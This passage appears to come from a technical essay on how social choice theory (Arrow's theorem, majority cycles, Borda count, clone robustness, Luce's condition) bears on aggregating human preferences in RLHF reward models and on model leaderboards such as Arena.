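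A developer who has to rank imperfect lists might still deny that Arrow's theorem is relevant. Arrow's independence condition compares the results for two different sets of individual preferences, but the members of a society have only one set at a time. Little (1952) began this line of objection in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, and the economist Paul Samuelson became its most active defender.

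Samuelson wanted to protect the "social welfare function" he and Abram Bergson had developed to rank economic outcomes for a society with given preferences. According to *The Death of Welfare Economics*, Arrow insisted from the start that his theorem was devastating for this function. Samuelson replied in 1967 that Bergson needed a ranking for just one profile of individual preferences: "It could be any one, but it is only one".

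Other economists responded by proving impossibility theorems for a single fixed profile. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Feldman and Serrano (2008) list versions by Robert Parks, by Peter Hammond, and by Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, all from 1976, and later ones by Robert Pollak, Kevin Roberts and Ariel Rubinstein. Independence imposes no restriction when there is only one profile, so these theorems typically replace it with *neutrality*. Neutrality requires that if each person ranks w against z the same way as they rank x against y, the collective ranking must also rank the two pairs the same way. The theorems also assume *diversity*, which requires the profile to contain enough different patterns of disagreement.

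Feldman and Serrano give a very short proof for two people. Suppose Ann ranks three options X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them Z, X, Y. Both prefer X to Y, so X goes above Y. There are three possibilities for X and Z:

- If X goes above Z, Ann has prevailed over Ben. By neutrality she prevails whenever they disagree in the same way, so she is a dictator.
- If Z goes above X, Ben is a dictator for the same reason.
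- If X and Z tie, Z must go above Y, because X does. Ben has then prevailed over Ann on Z against Y, and he is again a dictator.

The proof uses the strong Pareto condition to cover pairs on which one of them is indifferent. Borda count escapes this result much as it escapes Arrow's. It gives X three points, Z two and Y one, so Ann gets her way between X and Z, and Ben gets his between Z and Y, which violates neutrality.

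Larger groups need stronger assumptions. Pollak's version requires every possible pattern of rankings over three options to occur somewhere among the actual alternatives. Parks noted that his similar condition needs at least 3ⁿ alternatives for n people. For the 23, that is 94 billion, far more than the three shared answers. Feldman and Serrano need only a weaker condition, which requires just the patterns their proof uses.

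Personalised lists supply this diversity almost automatically. If every user strictly ranks three answers, we can produce any pattern of strict rankings over three lists by choosing which answer each user gets in each list. Serving people separately therefore avoids the need for a ranking when everybody can have their favourite, but it makes the single-profile theorem easier to apply when a developer still wants to rank the lists.

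### Samuelson's case against neutrality

Samuelson accepted the logic of the single-profile theorems but attacked neutrality, which he called "gratuitous" and ethically abhorrent. He imagined two people dividing 100 chocolates, each wanting as many as possible. If the first person has all 100, many observers would think it an improvement to give one to the second. But the preferences are the same for every further transfer, because the first person always opposes it and the second always favours it. Neutrality therefore implies that if the first transfer is an improvement, so is every other, and the second person should end up with all the chocolates.

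Feldman and Serrano reply that society could avoid this by treating every division as equally good, and that majority voting satisfies neutrality. Their reply shows that neutrality is consistent, but not that it is desirable. When a developer divides computing time between two users, how much each already has is surely relevant, and neutrality forbids taking it into account.

*The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005) supports Samuelson's conclusion with a rule that has no dictator and uses only people's rankings. The rule applies when people divide a fixed stock of goods. For each person, it finds the fraction of the whole stock that they would consider exactly as good as their own share. It then ranks divisions by the lowest of these fractions.

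Suppose Ann and Ben share ten hours on a fast model and ten on a careful one. Under the first division, Ann gets five fast hours and Ben gets everything else. Under the second, Ben gets five careful hours and Ann gets everything else. If Ann values a fast hour as much as three careful ones, her five fast hours are worth 37.5% of the whole stock to her. If Ben values both kinds of hour equally, his five careful hours are worth 25% of the stock to him. The rule prefers the first division, which leaves Ann with the smaller share, because its lowest fraction is higher.

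Suppose instead that Ann values careful and fast hours equally, and Ben values a careful hour as much as three fast ones. The fractions swap and the rule reverses its ranking. Yet in both cases Ann prefers the second division and Ben prefers the first, because each wants more of everything. The rule therefore violates Arrow's independence condition. It does so understandably, because it takes account of how much use each person can make of a small share. It never compares Ann's satisfaction with Ben's, but it does assume that the person with the lowest fraction should come first. A developer who measured shares against a different bundle could get a different ranking, so the choice of bundle needs a defence too.

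Fleurbaey and Mongin are less persuaded by Samuelson's claim that there is only one profile. Sen had pointed out that if the profile "could be any one", Samuelson was accepting an unrestricted domain after all, and rejecting only the conditions that connect the results for different profiles. Arrow likewise thought the real disagreement was over whether the rankings for different societies should be consistent with each other. Samuelson also praised Arrow's independence condition but condemned neutrality, even though Arrow derives a form of neutrality from independence and his other conditions when he proves that a group decisive for one pair of alternatives is decisive for all pairs.

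### Thousands of prompts or one constitution

The single-profile objection is weak when the rule is a training procedure. Labellers compare answers to thousands of prompts, and people's preferences differ from prompt to prompt, so each prompt can produce a different preference profile. Nobody can make a separate ethical judgment about each one. The developer has to fix a procedure in advance, so how it behaves across profiles matters in practice.

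Arrow's independence may not be the right kind of consistency to require. It applies when, for example, a developer collects new labels on the same answers a year later. Different prompts have different answers, so the more relevant question when comparing prompts is whether the same pattern of labels should always lead to the same result. In the idealised version of RLHF it does, because the loss function depends only on the labels. A 60–40 split over the tone of a poem counts exactly like a 60–40 split over whether to reveal a stranger's address. Samuelson's complaint about neutrality applies fully here. A developer can answer it by handling some subjects separately, but must then say which ones.

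A constitution, meaning a written list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow, is closer to what Samuelson had in mind. If a known group of people chooses once between a few drafts, they can argue about the drafts and their actual disagreement without deciding what would have happened if opinions had been different. With so few options, the profile may also lack the diversity that the impossibility theorems need. Feldman and Serrano give an example with three people and four options in which majority voting produces a consistent ranking and no dictator. They note that even a formal dictator may just be somebody whose ranking happens to match the outcome, as the ranking of any member of a like-minded majority would.

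This defence holds only if the choice is made once. If the developer revises the constitution every year, each revision will have a new profile, and people who lose a vote can reasonably ask whether the developer would have used the same method if they had been in the majority.

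## Whether the objective must handle every possible set of preferences

Arrow's proof needs unrestricted domain because it relies on a few awkward profiles, such as one in which three groups rank A, B and C in rotated orders. If such profiles never come up, the proof fails, and majority voting can meet all the other conditions. A developer could then drop unrestricted domain without losing anything. If the profiles are uncommon but possible, the developer needs to justify ignoring them.

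### Disagreement about one thing

Suppose a model can give a terse, a medium or a long answer, and people disagree only about length. Someone who likes terse answers best will prefer medium to long, and someone who likes long answers best will prefer medium to terse. Someone who likes medium best could rank the other two either way. That leaves four of the six possible rankings:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
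| Best | Terse | Medium | Medium | Long |
| Middle | Medium | Terse | Long | Medium |
| Worst | Long | Long | Terse | Terse |

Preferences are *single-peaked* when we can arrange the alternatives along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people then always produces a consistent ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) notes that majority voting also meets the Pareto condition, independence and non-dictatorship in this case.

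To see why, suppose the majorities form a cycle, preferring terse answers to medium ones, medium to long, and long to terse. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so somebody prefers both long to terse and terse to medium. That person ranks medium last, which nobody does if they disagree only about length. A cycle in the other direction also needs somebody who ranks medium last.

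When three people's preferences produce a cycle, each alternative is ranked first by one person, in the middle by another and last by the third. In 1966 Sen used this fact to state a weaker condition, *value restriction*, which requires that any three alternatives include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle or one that nobody ranks last. Any one of these is enough to rule out a cycle. Single-peaked preferences meet the condition because any three alternatives include one that nobody ranks last. Preferences might also meet it when a model can refuse a request or answer it in two different ways. People who want a refusal rank it first and everyone else ranks it last, so nobody ranks it in the middle. The profile of 23 people fails the condition, because for each of the three answers, someone ranks it first, someone ranks it in the middle and someone ranks it last.

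These results help only developers who use majority rule. Borda count, which standard RLHF approximates, violates independence even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose three people rank the answers terse, medium, long and two rank them medium, long, terse. Medium gets 7 points and terse 6. If the two people then move terse above long, terse rises to 8 points and overtakes medium, although nobody has changed how they rank terse against medium.

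### A second dimension

Answers usually differ in more than length. In the next example, the first coordinate is length and the second is technical detail. Each person prefers the answer closest to their ideal, and the entries are squared distances from that ideal.

| | Short, plain answer at (0, 0) | Long, plain answer at (4, 0) | Technical answer at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, ideal (1, 0) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
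| Ben, ideal (4, 1) | 17 | 1 | 8 |
| Cara, ideal (1, 3) | 10 | 18 | 1 |

Ann and Cara prefer the short answer to the long one, Ann and Ben prefer the long one to the technical one, and Ben and Cara prefer the technical one to the short one. Each person's preferences are reasonable, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

Gordienko and colleagues found a similar effect in data on AI benchmarks. They treated performance metrics as the voters and language models as the alternatives, using results on exam questions in 57 subjects. When all three metrics measured accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked in 99.98% of cases. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the figure fell to 39.79%. Majority voting still produced a consistent ranking in 80.84% of those cases, because single-peakedness guarantees consistency but isn't required for it. Metrics are not people, but the results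 show how much less common single-peakedness can become when voters judge the alternatives by different criteria.

### How often cycles occur

If three people each pick a ranking of three answers at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 5.6% (12 of the 216 possible profiles). In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu and colleagues instead draw at random the share of the population that holds each ranking, and get a similar figure of about 6%.

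The rate of cycles is low for three answers, but a language model can produce far more than three. If three people rank 300 answers at random, and the answers are divided into 100 separate sets of three, the chance that none of these sets contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three labellers, the chance of a cycle somewhere among n answers is at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. They extend this to a model in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a weight, and each person builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing among the remaining answers with probability proportional to their weights.

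A cycle among poor answers would hardly matter, since a well-trained model wouldn't give any of them. But Liu and colleagues also prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero as the number of answers, $n$, grows, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three labellers and almost as fast as $1/n$ with many.

These theorems hold the number of labellers fixed while the number of answers grows. If we instead fix the answers and add people, the model with unequal weights gives the opposite result. Each person has a two-thirds chance of preferring an answer of weight 2 to one of weight 1, so in a large population a majority will almost certainly prefer it. The majorities then follow the weights, so there is no cycle. The theorems also assume that people's disagreements are random and that no answer's weight is more than a fixed multiple of another's. They are good evidence about a few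 labellers judging many comparable answers, but weak evidence about a whole population.

Xiao and colleagues point out that when each pair of answers gets a single label, the labels can contain a cycle even if the population's preferences do not. Suppose a third of people like terse answers best, a third medium and a third long, and those who like medium best split evenly over the other two. A comfortable majority prefers medium to each alternative. If a different randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs, the labels still form a cycle 22% of the time. A developer who finds cycles in such a dataset can't conclude that the population's preferences contain them.

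Political elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in all but 2 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The share is lower, at 73.62%, for 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a more varied collection that includes Formula 1 seasons and the Tour de France. In that collection, 86% of the elections have a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of those that rank cities do. Another 28% of the city elections lack one because of ties rather than cycles, since some alternative ties at least one contest and loses none.

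None of these figures comes from people choosing between a chatbot's answers. Voters often see politicians along a line from left to right, which makes consistent majorities more likely. Answers to an open-ended prompt can differ in tone, length, accuracy and politics at once, so people may rank them more as they rank cities than as they rank council candidates.

A developer can choose a rule without knowing how common majority cycles are. Ranked pairs returns the majority ranking whenever the majorities are consistent, and it still returns a ranking when they form a cycle. Leaving ties aside, it can violate Arrow's independence condition only when at least one of the two profiles being compared contains a cycle. If cycles are rare, the developer therefore gets most of the benefit of a restricted domain without having to exclude any preferences. This seems better than a rule that works only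 if an assumption about people's preferences is true.

### The restriction built into reward models

Reward models bring in a restriction of their own. A common design uses a large neural network to turn a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called features. A small final layer then turns the features into a reward, in the simplest case by adding them up with a weight on each:

$$r_\theta(c) = \theta_1x_{c,1} + \theta_2x_{c,2} + \dots + \theta_dx_{c,d}.$$

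Here $x_c$ is the list of d features for answer c, and θ is the list of weights. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the features are fixed, each person ranks answers by a weighted sum of this kind, and the shared reward must also be such a sum. The paper calls this setting *linear social choice*.

The restriction is severe when there are few features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the example of three answers with values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. Depending on the sign of the weight, the answers are ranked from highest value to lowest or the reverse, so the other four of the six rankings are impossible. If the feature is length, the model cannot represent people who like medium-length answers best, and the shared reward can never put a medium-length answer first.

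With many features, people's rankings of the answers to a single prompt are no longer restricted. Unless the features line up in some special way, d of them are enough to produce any ranking of up to d + 1 answers. OpenAI's labellers saw at most nine answers to a prompt, and the networks that supply the features typically produce hundreds or thousands of them, so people can rank those answers in any order and Arrow's theorem applies in full. But a single set of weights has to score the answers to thousands of prompts, and it can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible rankings of all those answers. The developer therefore gets almost none of the help that a restricted domain could give, while the shared reward is still limited in the rankings it can express.

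Restricting the output to linear rewards makes aggregation harder. Every standard method in ordinary voting satisfies the Pareto condition, but linear rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate it. Ge and colleagues prove that the same is true of any strictly convex loss, and of any convex loss that never falls as the reward disagrees more with a label. The proof excludes trivial cases where giving every answer the same reward is already optimal.

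The same losses also violate *pairwise majority consistency*. Under this condition, if the majorities form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, the rule must return that ranking.

Ge and colleagues' counterexample needs only two features. Answer a has features (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0). Sixty percent of the people weight both features equally and rank the answers a, b, c. The other 40% want as little of the first feature as possible, ignore the second, and rank the answers c, b, a. The Bradley–Terry fit puts a weight of 0.27 on the first feature and none on the second, which gives a, b and c evenly spaced rewards of about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.

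Now add a near-copy of c with features (−0.01, 0.02). The larger group prefers it to c because it gains more on the second feature than it loses on the first. The smaller group also prefers it because it has less of the first feature. But the fitted reward depends only on the first feature, so it scores the copy below c even though everyone prefers the copy. Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of a and b, which keeps the fit almost unchanged when the new comparisons are included.

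These numbers come from Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), which adjusts the original example because one group's weights there don't produce its stated ranking. Rawat simulated the training 30 times with noisy labels. With 2,000 comparisons for each pair of answers, the Bradley–Terry fit violated both conditions every time. The error did little damage, though, because it involved two almost identical answers that most people ranked at the bottom, and the fit still ranked answer *a* first.

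Taking majority votes before fitting restores pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that in linear social choice, every rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate the Pareto condition. Sometimes the majorities form a ranking that no set of weights can produce, so the rule has to reverse at least one of them. Since it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, it may reverse a preference that everybody shares.

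Their repair, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, builds the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the remaining answers that some set of weights can place there without changing the positions already filled or overruling a unanimous preference. It picks the one that wins the most majority contests. The result satisfies both conditions. It also ranks an answer first if most people do, and keeps the winner first if someone moves it up their own ranking. In Rawat's simulation, it violated neither condition once each pair had 100 comparisons.

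The guarantee assumes that each person's ranking fits some weighting of the features. If someone's ranking doesn't, there may be no set of weights that respects every unanimous preference, and the procedure returns nothing. Unrestricted domain is therefore still a practical problem, because real labellers can submit rankings the method cannot handle.

### Larger models, better data and slack

Hollender and Kraiczy give a simpler explanation of the Pareto failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When people disagree about a pair of answers, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, because it strongly contradicts somebody's preference. Disagreement therefore limits how large the weights can be. Within that limit, the comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features have the most influence on the weights. As a result, the fitted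 reward can fail to favor a small improvement that everyone wants.

The failure can still occur with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards and for a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 answers, which is 112 for degree 10. So for any given degree, the failure occurs on some dataset, but a developer with a particular dataset may still be able to choose a model flexible enough to avoid it.

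They also show that better data can restore the Pareto condition for linear rewards. Under suitable assumptions, it is enough for the differences between compared answers to be the same size and to point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Real comparisons won't look like this unless somebody selects or reweights them, and even then the fitted reward can violate pairwise majority consistency.

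Hollender and Kraiczy think the Pareto condition matters most when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because large groups of people rarely agree unanimously. The counterexample needs only two voters with unequal influence, so a model trained on two principles could give the higher reward to a less helpful and more toxic answer.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy take the features and comparisons as given and measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying both conditions. They allow each answer a separate correction to its reward, called slack, and find the smallest total slack needed. For the answers with feature values 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 on the middle answer put it first. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it, but never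 a unanimous one. When each reward must exceed the next by at least η, the smallest total slack for m answers is at most $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$. That much slack is enough to rank the answers without using the features at all, and in some cases even the best weights reduce it by no more than half.

A developer can't calculate slack for answers that nobody has ranked, so only the weights are useful in practice. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the weights for each comparison they get wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on real data from groups of five people, who each ranked four statements written by a language model. The tests used 500 groups at a time and 768 features from an existing text model. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of other majority preferences, while the second version reversed 0.44% and 1.72%.

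The second comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't aim to follow majorities. The unanimous preferences are a fairer test, and the ordinary method occasionally fails it. Both sets of figures come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't measure how either reward would rank new statements.

### What the features leave out

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how changing a reward model's features affects disagreement. They measure how far the model falls short of predicting people's choices perfectly, and divide the shortfall into two parts. *Embedding loss* arises because the features fail to distinguish answers that people do distinguish. *Agreement cost* arises because no single reward can fit all the preferences that the features capture, for instance when those preferences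 form a cycle.

In one example, two-thirds of people prefer the first answer to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. Each answer has two yes-or-no features. If the reward model uses only the first feature, it can't distinguish the first answer from the third, so it must give them the same reward. If it uses both features, it can distinguish all three answers, but no set of rewards can reproduce the cycle of majority preferences.

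The best fit in both cases gives all three answers equal rewards, so it predicts an even split on every pair and makes the same total error. With two features, the error looks like a conflict between people. Removing one makes the same error look like a gap in the features, which hides the conflict without resolving it.

Dong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and argue that an intermediate number of features is often best. In their experiments on synthetic data and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi, the total shortfall was often lowest with an intermediate number. But extra features can't make the best possible fit worse, because the reward doesn't have to depend on them. So the pattern must come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards, and it is a poor reason for a developer to choose features that conceal disagreement.

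The choice of features therefore determines part of the aggregation before anyone has compared two answers. Suppose some people strongly dislike a condescending tone, others don't mind it, and none of the features measures it. The reward model then has to give a condescending answer and a respectful version of it the same score, and the developer is likely to treat conflicting labels on the pair as noise. Developers often take the features from a model trained for another purpose, so they may never consider which disagreements those features can represent.

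This restriction is harder to check than single-peakedness. A developer who assumes that people disagree only about length can check whether anyone ranks the medium answer last. To find a missing feature, the developer would have to collect several people's labels on pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, and record who gave each label. If the same people side with each other on pair after pair, they are probably responding to something the features leave out.

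## What decides the ranking once independence is gone

Standard RLHF approximates a Borda count, so the order of two answers depends on which other answers they are compared with, even ones so poor that no trained model would give them. Whoever picks those other answers can change the winner, even unintentionally.

Suppose 100 people compare answers A, B and B2, where B2 is a slightly worse version of B. Sixty rank them A, B, B2 and the other forty rank them B, B2, A. Borda count puts B first, with 140 points to A's 120. If the forty then move B2 to last place, A rises to 160 points and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A against B. If the developer leaves B2 out, A wins by 60 to 40. The table gives each answer's average win rate against the others.

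| | A | B | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rankings | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| The forty move B2 to last | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| No B2 | 60% | 40% | |

With the original rankings, Bradley–Terry training gives A a reward of about 0.31, B 0.62 and B2 −0.93. These rewards imply that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do. In the other two cases, A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, which implies the correct 60%. If the starting model gives every answer equally often and β (which sets how hard the developer trains on the reward) is 10, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time in the first case and A about 98% of the time in the other two. B2 therefore decides the result, even though it is nobody's favourite in any of the three cases.

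### The mix of opponents

Real datasets don't contain every answer equally often, and common answers count for more. Let μ(c) be the share of sampled answers that are c, and suppose the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently. The fitted rewards then rank answers by

$$S(a) = \sum_c \mu(c)\,p(a,c),$$

where p(a,c) is the share of people who prefer a to c, and each answer counts as winning half its comparisons with itself.

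In the original rankings, B does 10 percentage points worse than A when the opponent is A or B, and 40 points better when the opponent is B2. B therefore comes first if B2 makes up more than 20% of the sampled answers, and A comes first if B2 makes up less. The example is extreme because everyone prefers B to its near-copy, B2. If only 65% preferred B to B2, B2 would have to make up more than two-thirds of the sample for B to come first.

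If one set of rewards explained everybody's choices, the Bradley–Terry fit would recover the same rewards from almost any mix, given enough data. Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, relies on this. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a plain average of win rates can mislead when models face opponents of different strengths, so Arena ranks them by Bradley–Terry scores. But when people disagree as they do about A, B and B2, no score can fully correct for differences in opponents.

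The choice of opponents measurably affects rankings in practice. Some automated evaluations compare every model with one "anchor" model and use another language model as the judge. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares the resulting rankings with Arena's human ranking. Its figures imply that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on the order of about 71% of model pairs when the anchor is Athene V2 Chat and about 77% when it is GPT-4.1 Mini.

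Sampling also affects how well RLHF can serve people on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average utility RLHF achieves with the best any model could achieve while staying equally close to the starting model. If the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently, the worst-case ratio of the best to what RLHF achieves can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. If the draws are correlated, so that some answers are mostly compared with particular others, the worst-case ratio has no upper limit. The ratio may be much smaller for a typical dataset.

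### Near-copies in pairwise training

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies what happens when a dataset gains a near-copy of one of its answers. A developer can easily merge exact copies, but language models seldom repeat themselves word for word, so the paper considers *approximate clones*, which are answers that lie very close together on some measure of distance and that every annotator values almost equally. A training method is robust to them if a sufficiently close copy gets nearly the same reward as the original and adding it hardly changes any other reward.

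Standard fitting fails this test even with an exact copy and unlimited data. In the counterexample, answer a beats b in 64% of comparisons, b beats c in 64%, and c beats a in 55%. Adding up each answer's win rates, with one half for the comparison with itself, gives a 1.59, b 1.50 and c 1.41. Adding a copy of c, which ranks last, to the dataset raises b's total by 0.64 but a's by only 0.45, so b overtakes a, by 2.14 to 2.04.

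B2 changed the result in a different way. It helped B, its original, because everybody ranked B2 below B. An exact copy of c doesn't help c, but it helps whichever answer beats c most often.

Procaccia and his co-authors also produced the effect in a trained reward model. They had GPT-4o mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and used the same model to simulate annotators with three sets of tastes:

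| | 40% | 30% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Romance | Food | Art |
| Middle | Art | Romance | Food |
| Worst | Food | Art | Romance |

After training on 1,000 comparisons, the reward model gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. With a second dataset of the same size that also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which are close to those about food, art came first for the same reason as in the counterexample. 70% of these annotators prefer art to food, while 60% prefer food to romance, so extra answers about food help art and hurt romance.

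The study uses one prompt, simulated people and deliberately distinct categories. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris might be more balanced and that they don't know how common clones are in real data.

Their remedy is to give less weight to answers that have close neighbours. Leaving out a small penalty on large rewards, the new loss is

$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x,y)\,\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big).$$

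The weight w(x) is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to x than to any other answer in the dataset. Suppose the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset contains the answers at three corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of (1,1) at (0.9, 1), those two answers have a combined weight of 0.42, while (0,0) has 0.34 and (1,0) has 0.24. This method is robust to approximate clones if people's values change smoothly with distance. In the Paris study, it ranked romance first with both datasets.

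### Who chooses the distance

A still loses to B under the weighted method when B2 is included. Suppose the distance treats B and B2 as neighbours, so that A has a weight of one half and the other two have a quarter each. B2 then makes up 25% of the total, which is above the 20% threshold, so B wins. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people choose almost at random between neighbouring answers, whereas all 100 people here prefer B to B2.

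Whether real people choose almost at random between near-copies is partly an empirical question. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that people separate similar models more sharply than the models' scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. This is far from the unanimity in the example, but it means near-copies can matter more than their scores suggest.

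The result may not carry over to reward models, because Arena scores a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues present the connection as a hypothesis. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, they found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

In their data, similar wording predicted the extra decisiveness better than similar meaning did. The Paris study measured distance with embeddings (lists of numbers from a language model), which mostly capture meaning, so it may have used the less relevant kind of similarity.

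A developer also has to decide which differences count. A curt refusal and an apologetic one could be treated as near-copies that share one weight, or as separate answers, which would double the weight of refusals when other answers are compared with them. The labels can't settle this because, as Bakshi and co-authors note, pairwise votes alone don't reveal the full pattern of similarity between options. So the developer must supply a measure of distance from outside the labels, a definition of the possible answers, and a rule for turning distances into weights.

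### Menus of more than two answers

Luce's condition, that the odds between two answers don't depend on the other options, causes a related problem when people choose from a longer list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that guesses people's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half the votes. Adding "feline" shouldn't reduce support for "dog", but a model that satisfies Luce's condition and gives the three words equal rewards predicts that each will get a third.

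A reward model that assumes this condition can learn the opposite of what most people want. Suppose 60% of people like informative answers and 40% like concise ones, and each menu offers two informative answers and one concise one. Each informative answer gets 30% of the votes, so the concise answer wins with 40% and earns the highest reward.

The ranking depends on how often the starting model writes each kind of answer. Under Xu and colleagues' assumptions, if the model writes the more popular kind 80% of the time and each menu has four answers, about 66% of people must prefer that kind before it gets the higher reward. With only two answers, any majority is enough. A starting model that leans towards the popular kind makes that kind more likely to miss the higher reward, because votes for it are split among more answers.

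To test this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write concise answers and GPT-4 write more informative ones to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases, but accuracy fell below 50% when each training menu contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

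Xu and colleagues suggest turning each choice into several pairwise ones, though they warn that this could have other flaws. The conversion works if people rank every answer on the menu, as OpenAI's labellers did for InstructGPT, but not if they name only their favourite. In the three-answer example, naming only favourites would still let the concise answer beat each informative answer by 40 votes to 30, because someone who picks one informative answer never reveals that they also prefer the other to the concise one.

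Some methods fail even with pairs. *Inclusive learning* treats a language model's own probabilities as rewards and aims to make the model express each view as often as people hold it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40% prefer one that has 100. The method makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second, so the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour long answers because they have more equivalent wordings.

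Later evidence suggests violations of Luce's condition are real but modest. Bakshi and colleagues had four language models act as judges and choose from menus of two or three answers. If Luce's condition held, replacing an unrelated third answer with a near-copy of the first would not change the odds between the first and second. Across all prompts, the replacement raised the odds of choosing the second over the first by about 10%. Within individual prompts, the average shift was about 3%, which is consistent with no effect. Human voters might behave differently.

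### When the model supplies its own opponents

In practice, nobody sets the share of B2 directly. Conitzer and colleagues note that the answers people compare may be handwritten or sampled from a model, and that developers can gather more feedback during training. Procaccia and colleagues report that crowdworkers at Anthropic could ask about any topic, and that a language model often generates a new pair of answers for each comparison. The mix of opponents then depends on which answers the model tends to generate and what crowdworkers like to ask.

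Those habits change during training. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and B2 equally often. The first round of training favours B, and with β at 10 the trained model gives B about 95% of the time, A about 5% and B2 almost never. If the developer collects fresh comparisons from this model, B2's share is far below 20%, so the refitted reward ranks A first. This reverses the first round's result, even though the same people still hold the same opinions.

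With a majority cycle, the reversals can continue indefinitely. For the 23 people in the earlier example, C does best against an equal mix of answers. A model trained hard on the resulting reward mostly gives C, and B does best against C. Once the model mostly gives B, A does best, and once it mostly gives A, C does best again. The answer the final model favours therefore depends on when the developer stops. Mixing old comparisons with new ones would slow this down, but the developer would have to choose the proportions, which would also affect the result.

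### Copies on leaderboards

On a leaderboard the alternatives are whole models, and companies decide which ones to enter. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, given enough models and votes, a company gains under Arena's method by entering another copy of a model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. Each copy is scored on its own votes, which gives the company another chance at a lucky score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each company comes first 10% of the time. If one of them enters five copies instead, it comes first 36% of the time.

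In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. Hays and colleagues report that *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested identical copies on Arena itself, and one ranked several places above another, although their margins of error overlapped.

More votes would gradually remove this advantage, since it comes from chance, but not the effect that Procaccia and colleagues found, which comes from disagreement. Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model score higher than one its company ranked above it. A company would then have to guess which copy would be lucky, so it would gain almost nothing by entering several.

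Arena controls how often models meet. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) explains that Arena favours pairs whose results should reduce its uncertainty most, then divides the weight of each vote by the probability of choosing that pair. The scores therefore approximate what Arena would get by comparing all pairs equally often. Companies can still change the set of opponents by entering more models.

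### A comparison set that a developer can defend

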